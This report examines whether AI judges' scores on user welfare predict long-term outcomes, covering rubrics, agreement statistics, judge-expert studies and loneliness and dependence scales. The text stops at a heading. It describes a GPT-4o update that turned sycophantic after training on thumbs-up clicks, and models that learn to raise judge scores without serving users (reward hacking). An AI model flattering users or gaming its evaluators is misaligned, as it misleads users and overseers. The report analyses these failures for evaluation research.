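# Testing AI judges' verdicts on user welfare against long-term outcomes for real users

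## What an AI judge's verdict on user welfare is

An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare another model's replies against a rubric, a written standard with criteria and a scale. Chatbot developers have many more replies to assess than people could read, and a judge works fast and costs little. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) note in *LLJ Cards*, a guide to designing and documenting such evaluations, that the practice has spread from machine learning into the social sciences.

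Developers often ask an AI judge to assess something fairly concrete, such as whether a summary covers the main points of an article. But they can also prompt it with a broad principle, such as that replies should serve the user's long-term interests. The judge's score or choice on that principle is a welfare verdict. Few researchers have tested whether welfare verdicts predict how users fare weeks or months later.

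Chatbots are usually trained on what people like at the time. Raters compare candidate replies and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes similar replies more likely (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). This suits tasks where a rater can see at once whether an answer is good, such as writing code that has to run. It suits advice about a friendship less well, because the reply a person wants to hear may not be the one that does them good. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, using a reward signal (a score that training tries to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree, which according to *SpecEval* (2025) ran against OpenAI's own written guidelines. OpenAI withdrew the update. In an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it promised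 better measures of real-world usefulness "over the long term".

Training directly on long-term results is hard. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, in which the effects of a conversation on someone's life appear late, the data on them are sparse and noisy, and training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful. Welfare verdicts are plentiful because a judge can produce one for every reply, seconds after the chatbot writes it.

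### The principle

Suppose a user writes that their friends "drain" them and asks whether to stop seeing them. The chatbot answers that feeling drained is reason enough, that the user doesn't owe anyone their evenings, and that two months away from the whole group would be a good start. It adds that the user can come and talk to it whenever the evenings feel long. OpenAI discussed a similar case in its August 2025 post, writing that when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons with them rather than give an answer.

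Two companies have published principles that bear on such a reply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. In the text as of June 2026, Anthropic wants Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", beyond the user's immediate interests. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when that is against their real interest, and acceptable reliance is the kind a person would "endorse on reflection". If someone leans on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support in their life. The company includes "fostering isolation" among the things people commonly see as corrosive. It also lists paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, so a lecture on the value of friendship would conflict with the principles too.

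OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company rewrote on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document had been reorganized around five values, and two of them, human agency and care, bear on the example. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reproduces the passage closest to the case. OpenAI writes there that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its users, while a model that privately decides what someone really wants risks "paternalism or worse". According to OpenAI, the model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked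 consequences or to a chance to think more deliberately, and may raise these things. But it should not treat a guess about where the user's thinking will end up as the user's own choice.

Both companies reject approval-seeking and paternalism, but developers working from their two texts would probably write different rubrics. Anthropic's wording leads to criteria about how the user's life goes and who else is in it, while OpenAI's leads to a criterion about whether the reply helped the user deliberate. The fictional reply does poorly either way, since it settles the question for the user, steers them away from the whole group and offers the assistant as company. The case would be harder if the friends belittled the user, who might then need some distance from them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult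 cases, and a rubric that relies on those examples would have the same weakness.

### From principle to score

Chehbouni and colleagues use a four-level scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The first level is the background concept, which includes everything people might mean by a word such as "well-being". The second is the systematized concept, the one definition that the evaluator adopts. Anderson and colleagues offer one possible definition, that well-being is the extent to which an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, as opposed to their mood in the moment. The third level is the indicators, the instruments that assign scores to cases. Here the indicator is the judge together with its prompt. The fourth level is the scores themselves. Under this scheme, a measurement is valid when one can meaningfully interpret the scores in terms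 of the systematized concept.

The prompt for the example might run as follows. The developer casts the judge as a reviewer concerned with the user's long-term interests, pastes in the conversation, and requests a whole number from 1 (works against those interests) to 5 (clearly serves them) on three criteria:

- whether the reply helps the user notice consequences they may have overlooked;
- whether it supports the user's ties with other people;
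- whether it leaves the choice with the user.

The judge returns 2, 1 and 3, with a sentence of explanation for each. The developer averages these to get a welfare verdict of 2 on the reply.

That number depends on several choices that the principle did not specify. The same reply would get 1 if the final score were the lowest criterion score, and 2.5 if the criterion on other people were left out. Chehbouni and colleagues therefore want anyone who uses a judge to record how they selected and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss, whose values they embed, and how they computed the final score. The judge also worked from the conversation alone, which did not show what the friends are like or whether the user had been withdrawing from people for months for some other reason.

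### What the developer does with the score

The verdict can be used as a reward signal. Suppose the chatbot also produced a second reply to the same question. This reply asked what happens at these meetings and whether one friend or all of them cause the strain, then suggested seeing people singly for a while. The judge gives it a 4. Training on the two scores makes replies like this one more likely and replies like the first, which scored 2, less likely. Training on human preferences works in much the same way, except that a human rater judges the replies.

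A developer can also use the judge as a release check, without using it in training. It would put a few hundred such questions to a new version of the model, run the judge on every reply, and hold the version back if too many scored below 3. Developers have reason to want such checks because a model may not follow a published principle. Anthropic warns in the preface to its constitution that Claude may not always live up to it, and OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes a collection of difficult prompts that the company had begun to assemble to test how well models adhere to each principle.

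In October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model so that it would recognise when someone treats it as their main source of emotional support, and encourage them to seek contact with real people and professional help. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI would hold future models to the same expectation, and that the company claimed to have reduced replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted by 65% to 80%. The figures came from OpenAI's own evaluations and from review by clinicians. They count replies, so they don't show whether any user became less attached to the chatbot.

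Errors in a judge matter more in training than in a release check. In a release check, a judge that overrates a certain kind of reply may let through one poor version, which the developer can correct later. In training, the model will tend to learn to produce the kind of reply the judge overrates. If any mention of a friend or a therapist earns an extra point, for example, the model will tend to add one whether or not it fits. Anderson and colleagues connect this to reward hacking, the known tendency of a system under training to raise its score on a stand-in measure without achieving the intended goal.

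### Repetition, agreement and forecast

A claim that a judge "works" can mean that it gives the same score when it rates the same input twice, that it agrees with human raters, or that its score predicts what happens to the user. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

To check whether a score is repeatable, a developer runs the judge twenty times on the same conversation with the same rubric. The score is reliable if the judge returns 2 nearly every time, but if it returns anything from 1 to 4, the score depends more on the run than on the reply. The developer can also check whether the score holds after small changes to the prompt's wording. Chehbouni and colleagues list reliability separately from validity, since a judge can return the same wrong score every time.

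Inter-rater agreement is how far two raters, human or machine, give the same scores to the same material. Here the developer would recruit people, perhaps clinicians, to score the reply about the friends with the same rubric, and compare their scores with the judge's. Chehbouni and colleagues say the last step in validating a judge is typically to compare it with a chosen reference, and they attribute much of the adoption of judges to strong alignment with human ratings. They also caution that agreement with human ratings captures only one aspect of validity. Experts can also help earlier, by developing the rubric. OpenAI worked with over 90 physicians in more than 30 countries to build rubrics for complex conversations of several turns. This gives a rubric professional standing, but a physician who rates a reply does not learn what happened to the person who received it.

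An outcome is something that researchers measure about the user after the conversations, such as loneliness four weeks later. Anderson and colleagues also name reduced regret, progress toward goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs, all of which may show only days or weeks afterwards. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome that researchers measure later and independently of the score. Independence matters because if the same judge also rated the user's later chats for signs of loneliness, any bias in the judge could affect both scores and make them correlate even if neither reflected the user's actual life.

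Suppose a thousand users ask about friends they find draining, the judge scores the reply each user gets, and researchers measure every user's loneliness four weeks later. The judge has predictive validity for loneliness to the extent that its scores predict which users will be lonelier. The scores might predict loneliness but not regret, so a claim of predictive validity always needs to name the outcome and the interval.

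A judge can be perfectly consistent and agree closely with clinicians, yet fail to predict users' long-term outcomes. For example, both may rate a long break from friends as harmful when it isn't for the kind of people who ask this question. A judge that disagrees with clinicians could, in principle, predict outcomes better than they do. An inconsistent judge will predict poorly because its scores vary by chance.

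### Two readings of a verdict

The score of 2 for the reply about the friends could be a forecast that a user who receives that reply is likely to end up worse off than a user who receives the other one. It could also be a finding that the reply falls short of a norm, such as that a chatbot should not encourage people to replace their friends with it. A reply can fall short of such a norm without leaving the user worse off, just as a doctor who lies to a patient violates a norm even if the patient recovers.

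Outcomes directly test only the forecast. If the users who received low-scoring replies do as well as everyone else, the forecast was wrong, but that doesn't change whether those replies broke the norm. People disagree about whether the norm itself needs evidence from outcomes to justify it. The published principles can be read both ways. Anthropic's phrase about long-term flourishing refers to how a person's life goes, which researchers can follow up, while OpenAI's passage on reflection concerns how the model treats a person's decision at the time.

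Testing the forecast requires welfare verdicts on real users' conversations and outcomes for the same users, collected weeks or months later. Researchers must match each person's scores to that person's outcome, so averages from separate groups are not enough. If a new version of a chatbot earns higher scores in spring, and a survey of other users finds less loneliness in summer, nobody can tell whether the people who received the better-scoring replies are the ones who feel less lonely.

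## How judges are checked today: against human raters and user approval

Developers checking a welfare judge seldom have outcome data for the users whose conversations it scored. Ratings are much easier to collect, because a clinician can score a reply as soon as they read it and users press thumbs-up buttons unpaid. So the published checks mostly compare a judge's scores with those of experts, lay people or other judges.

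### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest comparison is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. A high percentage can come cheaply, though. If a judge and a clinician each accept nine replies out of ten, they will agree on most replies even if neither reads them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

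Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but chose which replies to accept at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. In the invented example below, a judge and a clinician mark replies as acceptable or unacceptable in two sets of 60, one with many bad replies and one with few.

| | Many bad replies | Few bad replies |
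|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 25 | 49 |
| Judge accepts, clinician rejects | 5 | 5 |
| Judge rejects, clinician accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 25 | 1 |
| Observed agreement | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.07 |

When many replies are bad, the judge and the clinician each accept 30 of the 60. If they picked at random, they would both accept a quarter of the replies and both reject another quarter, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.833 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.67. When few are bad, each accepts 54. Chance agreement rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and kappa falls to 0.07, although the raters agree as often as before. A developer who published only the 83% agreement would hide that the judge missed five of the six replies the clinician rejected.

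The left-hand column reproduces a real result from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), in which experts reviewed a sample of an AI judge's verdicts on chatbot behaviour. The majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667, which implies chance agreement of about 50%.

Many judges score on a scale, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa allows for this by penalising each disagreement by the square of its size. Researchers commonly call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC), another common statistic, also has a maximum of 1. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from differences between raters or from noise.

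### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

The most detailed recent comparison of AI judges, experts and lay people on emotional support comes from Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*. They collected 2,991 posts from four Reddit communities, two for venting and two for advice. GPT-5.6 wrote three replies to each post, one with no special instructions, one as a close friend of the poster and one as the poster's licensed therapist. Two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the roughly 9,000 replies on nine behaviours that the team, which included a clinical psychologist, had drawn from research on how people regulate each other's emotions. The judges first decided whether each behaviour was present, and if so rated its strength from 1 to 4.

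A factor analysis sorted the nine behaviours into three groups, based on which ones tend to occur together. Soothe covers telling users their feelings are understandable, calming them and affirming their worth. Reframe covers offering another interpretation, explaining why people react this way and gently questioning the user's moral view of the situation. Endorse covers agreeing with the user about what caused the trouble, agreeing with their judgement of other people, and intensifying their emotion. For example, a chatbot endorses when it tells someone that feeling drained is reason enough to stop seeing their friends. Endorse was almost unrelated to the other two groups, so a very comforting reply may take the user's side completely or not at all.

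The friend and therapist instructions both produced more soothing replies than the default, but they had opposite effects on Reframe and Endorse. Measured in standard deviations (SD), which reflect the spread of scores, the therapist replies scored 0.22 higher than the default on Reframe and 0.10 lower on Endorse. The friend replies scored 0.08 lower on Reframe and 0.21 higher on Endorse. These shifts are small, but they appeared in each judge's scores separately and held when other models wrote the replies. Chi and colleagues worry about Endorse because of research on co-rumination, in which friends support each other by repeatedly discussing their troubles and so stay focused on the distress. They also accept that endorsing can be right, for instance when someone really has treated the user unfairly.

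To check the judges, the team recruited two annotators from a university's professional counselling programme. Each coded 60 of the replies without knowing which instructions had produced them or how the judges had scored them. The table gives the resulting agreement as quadratic-weighted kappa. Its last row is for lay readers the team recruited later.

| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
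|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The two AI judges with each other | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Lay readers' average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

On Endorse, each judge matched the experts' average better than the experts matched each other. Chi and colleagues caution that this does not make the judges better than the experts, because averaging two people's scores smooths out some of their individual quirks and so is easier to match. The experts' low agreement with each other matters more. Their kappa was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so the human standard for the behaviour that most concerns the study came from two people who may have agreed only a little better than chance. The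 two judges agreed with each other most consistently of all, which could mean that they are accurate or that language models interpret text in similar ways. The researchers warn that AI judges may have the same blind spots as AI-written text.

The team then showed replies to 94 American adults on Prolific, a site that recruits paid study participants. Each person read one post and its three replies, without being told that a model had written them, and scored the replies on a plain-language version of the rubric. The researchers counted a behaviour as present when both experts had marked it. The lay majority caught 18 of the 30 instances of Endorse, or 60%, and agreed 86% of the time when both experts had marked Endorse as absent. The lay readers barely agreed with one another about Endorse (ICC 0.08). For Soothe, they caught 86% of the instances but also saw soothing in many replies where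 the experts saw none.

The 60% is uncertain because it comes from 30 instances, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 42% to 75%. Averaged lay scores for Endorse also matched the experts' average about as well as the two experts matched each other, though averaging makes the lay readers' agreement look stronger. The helpfulness result is more reliable. Readers rated the friend replies 2.87 and the therapist replies 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference within the margin the team had set in advance as too small to matter. A developer who relied on helpfulness ratings would not learn that one set of replies took the user's side more often.

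### Where judges and experts differ

In a larger study, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 one-turn exchanges from counselling datasets, each with a human reply and replies from nine chatbots. Three experts with psychiatric training rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, without knowing who or what had written it. Four AI judges did the same: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all four.

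The researchers computed two kinds of intraclass correlation (ICC). Consistency is high when a judge puts the chatbots in the same order as the experts, even if it scores all of them too high. Absolute agreement also requires the scores to match. The judges' consistency ran from 0.85 to 0.95 on guidance and informativeness. It was nearly as high on empathy, but GPT-4o gave an average score of 4.78 where the experts gave 3.96, and the other three judges overrated empathy by about 0.6 to 0.7 points. On safety, consistency ranged from 0.26 to 0.69, and Badawi and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet automate such ratings reliably.

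The effect of a judge's generosity depends on how the developer uses the score. If a judge adds the same 0.8 points to every reply's score, the better replies still score higher, and training on the scores would push the model in much the same direction. But a release check with a fixed cut-off would pass replies that the experts would have rejected.

The high consistency figures measure how well a judge ranks the nine chatbots, not how well it scores a single reply, because Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over all the conversations before comparing judges with experts. A reward signal has to tell one reply from another. On safety, the judges may have been better at spotting unsafe replies than the low ICC implies, but the set had too few such replies to show it. The experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots all fell between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, which left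 little difference for any judge to reproduce. Scores bunched at one end make agreement statistics low, as in the right-hand column of the kappa table.

Agreement between judges and people also varies with the quality being rated. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared a panel of three AI judges with 151 lay raters on how 25 language models behave. The judges rated 2,500 replies and the people rated a sample of 300, and Contreras correlated the two sets of average ratings across the models. The correlation was 0.63 for guardedness, meaning caution and a readiness to refuse ambiguous requests. It was 0.25 for deference, meaning that a model keeps to what the user asked and withholds its own judgement. The confidence interval for deference ran from −0.21 to 0.59, so it is unclear whether judges and people agree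 about that quality at all.

The low correlations are partly due to noise in the human ratings. When Contreras split the ratings randomly in half and compared the halves, the estimated reliability was 0.62 for guardedness and only 0.31 for deference, and even a perfect measure cannot correlate strongly with ratings that noisy. Still, a rubric for user welfare will need criteria more like deference than refusal, because judging whether a reply leaves the decision with the user takes interpretation, while a refusal is usually easy to see. The judges also seem to have treated verbosity mostly as length. Their verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

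Judge models can agree closely with one another but only modestly with people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health (2026)* reports both results. Simulated users with different psychological vulnerabilities talked to chatbots, and a judge scored the conversations for risk. Two judge models' scores correlated at 0.91, and scores stayed stable when the researchers repeated the simulations. When 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings to individual turns, their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with one another's. Agreement was higher for whole conversations, where one psychiatrist's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.73 with the judge's. The title's claim of clinical validation rests on these four tests, which involved clinicians but no patients, and simulated users have no condition that could later improve or worsen.

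### What developers and benchmark makers compare their scores with

OpenAI's fullest account of a welfare-related check is *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which covers the October 2025 change to ChatGPT's default model. The company wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad replies when a user shows signs of psychosis or mania, self-harm, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal replies and some by rating the model's. On over 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an automated evaluation scored the new model 97% compliant with the taxonomy, up from 50% for the August version. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 replies across all three topics. For emotional reliance, they counted 42% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from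 GPT-4o.

In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI says it used language models as graders and built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The August model's low score is therefore partly a result of how OpenAI chose the questions. The clinicians' review is a check from outside the automated system, but its baseline was GPT-4o, while the automated evaluation's was the August GPT-5. OpenAI does not report how often its automated graders and the clinicians agreed on the same reply. That figure is needed to validate the graders even by the usual standard of agreement with human raters.

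The clinicians agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI describes as fair. How far this exceeds chance depends on how many replies they found undesirable. If it was half, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54, and if it was one in five, 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI published neither the split nor a kappa. Attachment to a chatbot at the expense of other relationships also builds up over many conversations, so a score for single replies misses much of it.

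Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation, released HumaneBench in 2025 to measure whether chatbots protect people's well-being. Its eight principles include long-term well-being (Rumage, 2025). *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025) reports that the benchmark consists of 800 scenarios scored by a panel of three AI judges, and that people also score manually to check the panel. Scores run from −1 to 1. ForkLog reported that 10 of the 15 models tested lacked reliable safeguards against manipulation, and that models did 16% better on average when prompted to be helpful. The 16% improvement shows that the score responds to a change in the model's instructions, but showing that the change benefits users would require evidence from users themselves.

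ImpactBench, the source of the 0.667 kappa, tests ten models on 809 metrics in six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say it is meant to help developers anticipate effects on people before they occur. Their expert review checked whether the conversations were plausible and whether the judge had labelled the chatbot's behaviour correctly. They acknowledge that evaluations of this kind must ultimately relate behaviour to validated human outcomes, which ImpactBench does not yet do.

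Smaller projects have checked their judges less thoroughly. *InvisibleBench* (2025), which covers chatbots for family caregivers, published scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as provisional, "pending human calibration". It planned to treat the judge as valid once its scores correlated above 0.70 with the median of three experts. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, has the same judge score conversations with an ordinary 1–10 rubric and then with a strict one that splits each metric into five yes-or-no criteria. The gap shows how lenient the ordinary rubric is. A second judge model also scores every conversation. Contreras's results give a reason for caution about checking one model against another. On responsiveness, a broad factor close to helpfulness, the judges' ratings correlated 0.53 with the models' questionnaire answers about themselves, while human ratings of the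 same behaviour correlated only 0.18 with those answers. Contreras treats this as suggestive because it covers only 25 models. But a developer who had used the judges to validate the questionnaires, or the questionnaires to validate the judges, would have thought both were valid.

*LLJ Cards* proposes a reporting standard for evaluations that use AI judges. Chehbouni and colleagues put 45 questions on five cards, covering the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the pilot phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge itself. They want developers to publish the exact prompt and model version, test the judge on hard cases as well as typical ones, and explain what harm a wrong score could do. They also object to the common practice of citing someone else's validation of a judge and then using the judge on a different task. Two of the questions concern the validity of the scores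 in general terms. A study of later outcomes would be one way to answer them, but none of the 45 questions specifically requires one.

### User approval as the yardstick

User approval is a risky standard for testing a welfare judge, though it might seem better than the opinion of clinically trained strangers because it is the users' welfare that is at stake. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI trained partly on thumbs-up clicks, and then withdrew, shows the risk. If OpenAI had tested a welfare judge by how well its scores matched the thumbs-up rate, the best match might well have been a judge that gave flattery high scores.

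Public leaderboards, which rank models by asking visitors to compare two models' replies, pose related problems. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) criticises them for unrepresentative samples of users and for systematic gaming by those who want their models to rank high.

Expectations distort approval even without any gaming. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT and Claude models. Participants first read a landing page about their model, which for two-thirds of them made it sound better or worse than it was. Those who read the inflated description then rated the model's intelligence 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who read the understated one. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The gap in ratings narrowed with use but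 did not close.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's impression. Whether the model had met the person's expectations predicted it, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence, and so did the change in how confident they felt about working with the model. The quality of the work they had produced with the model did not predict the change in impression. Its coefficients were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, and neither differed reliably from zero.

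This evidence has limits. Each person reported their impressions, expectations and confidence in a single session, and such answers tend to correlate. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, though its scores correlated with human raters' scores about as well as the raters' scores did with each other. The tasks were also impersonal, so it is unclear whether people would rate a chatbot's advice about their marriage in the same way. But an employer's message is easier to assess than marriage advice, because its writer can check it against the job description. If users' impressions diverged from quality on such messages, it would be surprising if they tracked it closely when results take months to appear.

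### Agreement without prediction

Suppose three clinicians and an AI judge score replies to 100 people who have just been through a breakup. All four score on the assumption that people recover faster if they go over what happened in detail every evening. Half of the users get replies inviting them to tell the story again, and every rater gives those replies a 5. The other half get replies about plans for the coming week, and every rater gives those a 2, so the raters agree perfectly (kappa = 1).

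Four weeks later, researchers ask all 100 people how lonely they are. If retelling the story made no difference, the two halves will be about equally lonely, and the scores will not have predicted loneliness. If it kept people dwelling on the breakup, the users whose replies scored 5 will be lonelier, the opposite of what the scores predicted. Adding ten more clinicians with the same training would leave kappa at 1 without correcting the mistake. The AI judge would not help either, because its developer probably adjusted the prompt until its scores matched the clinicians', which would have built in the same belief about retelling.

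One reason agreement matters for prediction is that when raters score the same reply differently for no good reason, their scores contain noise, which weakens any forecast. A very low kappa therefore suggests a problem with either the judge or the people it was compared with. A high kappa shows that the raters apply the same standard, but not that the standard is good. Psychotherapy researchers have long had observers rate therapists' sessions, and could compare those ratings with how the patients did.

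In some studies, the raters are making forecasts that no one checks. Badawi and colleagues defined helpfulness as a reply's capacity to reduce distress and improve the user's emotional state. Their experts' scores averaged about 3.9 out of 5, and the four judges' averages were 0.4 to 0.75 points higher. The judges may have been too generous, which is the usual reading, but the experts were also guessing, from a single exchange, and no one had asked the people who wrote the messages whether the replies made them feel better.

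## How loneliness, dependence and well-being are measured over time

Researchers mostly use self-report questionnaires to measure how chatbot users are doing, and psychologists often wrote these questionnaires for other purposes. A judge's scores may not match a measured outcome because the judge is wrong, or because the questionnaire barely captures what happened to the user.

Three recent studies used the main questionnaires. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people chatted with ChatGPT. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT users who were paid to give up AI assistants for two weeks with users who gave them up for one day. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues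 (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Character.AI is a platform for chatting with invented characters.

### The questionnaires

| Scale | Items and range | One item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness scale, short version | 8 items, 1 (never) to 4 (often) | I don't have enough company |
| Lubben social network scale, short version | 6 items, 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine people or more) | How many friends could you ask for help? |
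| Affective dependence scale, craving items | 5 items, 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | I couldn't cope without the chatbot |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 items, 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | I often open the chatbot without having meant to |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, short selection | 6 items, 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | I'm happy with how my life is going |

A person's score is the average of their answers, after the researchers reverse any items worded in the opposite direction.

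Researchers often report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. For the UCLA scale, alpha was 0.82 among patients and 0.78 in a comparison group in *Depression and loneliness in Jamaicans with sickle cell disease*, and 0.77 among older adults in *Network analysis of sleep disorders, anxiety, and loneliness* (2026). The eight items correlate 0.91 with the original 20-item scale. In *Psychometric properties of the short-form UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) among Chinese adolescents*, alpha was 0.815 with all eight items and 0.878 without the two positively worded ones. One of those two is about being outgoing. Outgoing people can be lonely, and a chatbot could hardly affect this part of the score because temperament is unlikely to change in four weeks.

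Studies also label the answers differently. The older adults chose from never, sometimes, often and always, so a 3 meant "often". In the trial by Fang and colleagues, a 3 meant "sometimes", so comparing averages between the two studies is risky.

Fang and colleagues use the Lubben scale to measure what they call socialization, but four of its six questions concern how many relatives and friends a person could confide in or ask for help. Only two concern people they have seen or heard from in the past week. Someone who stops having dinner with four friends and phones each of them on Sunday instead would get the same score. The scoring is also uneven, since going from four friends to five adds a point but going from five to eight adds nothing. Fang and colleagues cite a validation study of the scale in older adults from three European populations, but their own participants lived in the United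 States and were 40 on average.

Psychologists wrote the dependence items about other people, and Fang and colleagues reworded them to be about a chatbot. Rewording can change how well items work, so evidence for the original scale may not apply to the new version. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (2026) adapted the same items for adolescents and had five experts rate their relevance and clarity, which gave a content validity index of 0.96 out of 1. This means the experts found the items suitable, but it doesn't show whether a teenager who scores high is worse off a year later.

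Yu and colleagues developed the problematic use scale with 1,040 Taiwanese adults. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reports that the scale had high internal consistency and test–retest reliability (people who answered twice got similar scores). The review says each of the eleven items has four answer options, but the maximum total it gives, 55, requires five. Fang and colleagues are also inconsistent, giving the range as 1 to 5 in most places and 1 to 4 in one. At least seven questionnaires now measure the same problem. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found that many researchers wrote their own questionnaire or borrowed one designed for computers or social media, and that most studies surveyed people only once.

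The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving covers many aspects of well-being. Zhang and colleagues used six of its items, one each on life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Alpha for the six items was 0.88 in the first survey and 0.89 in the second. Averaging such different items can hide a change, because a user who becomes more satisfied with life but feels less part of a community may end up with the same score.

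### Daily reports and usage records

People who fill in weekly or monthly questionnaires have to rely on memory. Experience sampling reduces this problem by asking a few short questions every day. Zhao and colleagues used eleven such surveys to ask participants about their mood, how many people they had dealt with, and how much time they had spent socializing and working. Daily answers also show when a change begins. In this study, the gap between the groups in time spent socializing widened over the two weeks, which a single survey at the end could not have shown.

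Fang and colleagues had participants rate their emotional state before and after each day's chat. These ratings, like thumbs-up clicks, measure only the user's immediate reaction.

Usage logs don't depend on memory, but they need interpretation. Fang and colleagues estimated the time participants spent from the messages they exchanged, and got an average of 5.3 minutes a day when participants had been asked for at least five. Logs also cover only chatbot use. To measure time with other people, Zhang and colleagues asked a single question about the past week, with six answers from under ten minutes a day to over three hours. The question included coworkers, so someone in a busy office could pick the top answer without having seen a friend.

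### Scores that hardly change

In the MIT trial, the coefficient linking starting loneliness to final loneliness was 0.88, so two otherwise similar people who started one point apart ended 0.88 points apart on average. The coefficients were 0.87 for the Lubben scale, 0.76 for dependence and 0.72 for problematic use. Well-being was also stable over the year that Zhang and colleagues studied, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.75.

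A coefficient below 1 might suggest that the loneliest people got better and the least lonely got worse. Fang and colleagues warn that it could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time. Suppose that nobody's underlying loneliness changed and that each score was the person's true level plus random error. The coefficient would then be:

coefficient = variance of true levels / variance of scores = reliability

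A scale with a reliability of 0.88 would produce the trial's result even if no one had changed. The published alphas are lower, between 0.77 and 0.82. Either the scale was more reliable in this trial, or people repeat answering habits, such as avoiding the extremes, from one survey to the next.

Random error matters most for individuals, because it largely cancels out when researchers compare the averages of large groups. Starting loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 and a reliability of 0.88, so the typical error in one score is 0.77 × √(1 − 0.88), or 0.27 points. A change between two surveys contains two such errors, and its typical error is 0.27 × √2, or 0.38 points. Moving one answer by one step shifts a person's average by 0.125, so a shift of three steps is ordinary noise. A test of a welfare judge compares individual users, and this noise would make even an excellent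 judge look mediocre.

### Scores at the floor

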